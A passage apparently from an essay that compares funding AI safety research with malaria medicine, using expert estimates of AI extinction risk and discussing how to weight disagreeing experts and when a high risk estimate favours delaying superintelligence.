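Several of these figures err in favor of safety research. The AI researchers were asked about permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, and some people would survive a loss of power. The estimates also cover different periods. Even so, malaria medicine at $4,000 a life is the better choice in both columns under LeCun's estimate, and safety research is better in both under Hinton's. For the three estimates between them, the better choice depends on how effective the research is.

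Someone who can't decide between two experts should weight their estimates by how credible each seems, rather than adopt the lower one. If LeCun and Hinton seem equally credible, the average is about 25 per cent, and even one chance in ten that Hinton is right gives 5 per cent. However, the most fearful person has the most influence on an average. The named experts are also a poor sample, because people who think the danger is negligible have less reason to publish a number.

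A very high estimate of the risk doesn't automatically justify a larger budget. Someone may put the risk at 95 per cent because they think the alignment problem is close to impossible to solve in the time available. If they are right, a billion dollars of research would remove a much smaller share of the risk than either column assumes, and the money might do more good if it went to people trying to delay superintelligence.
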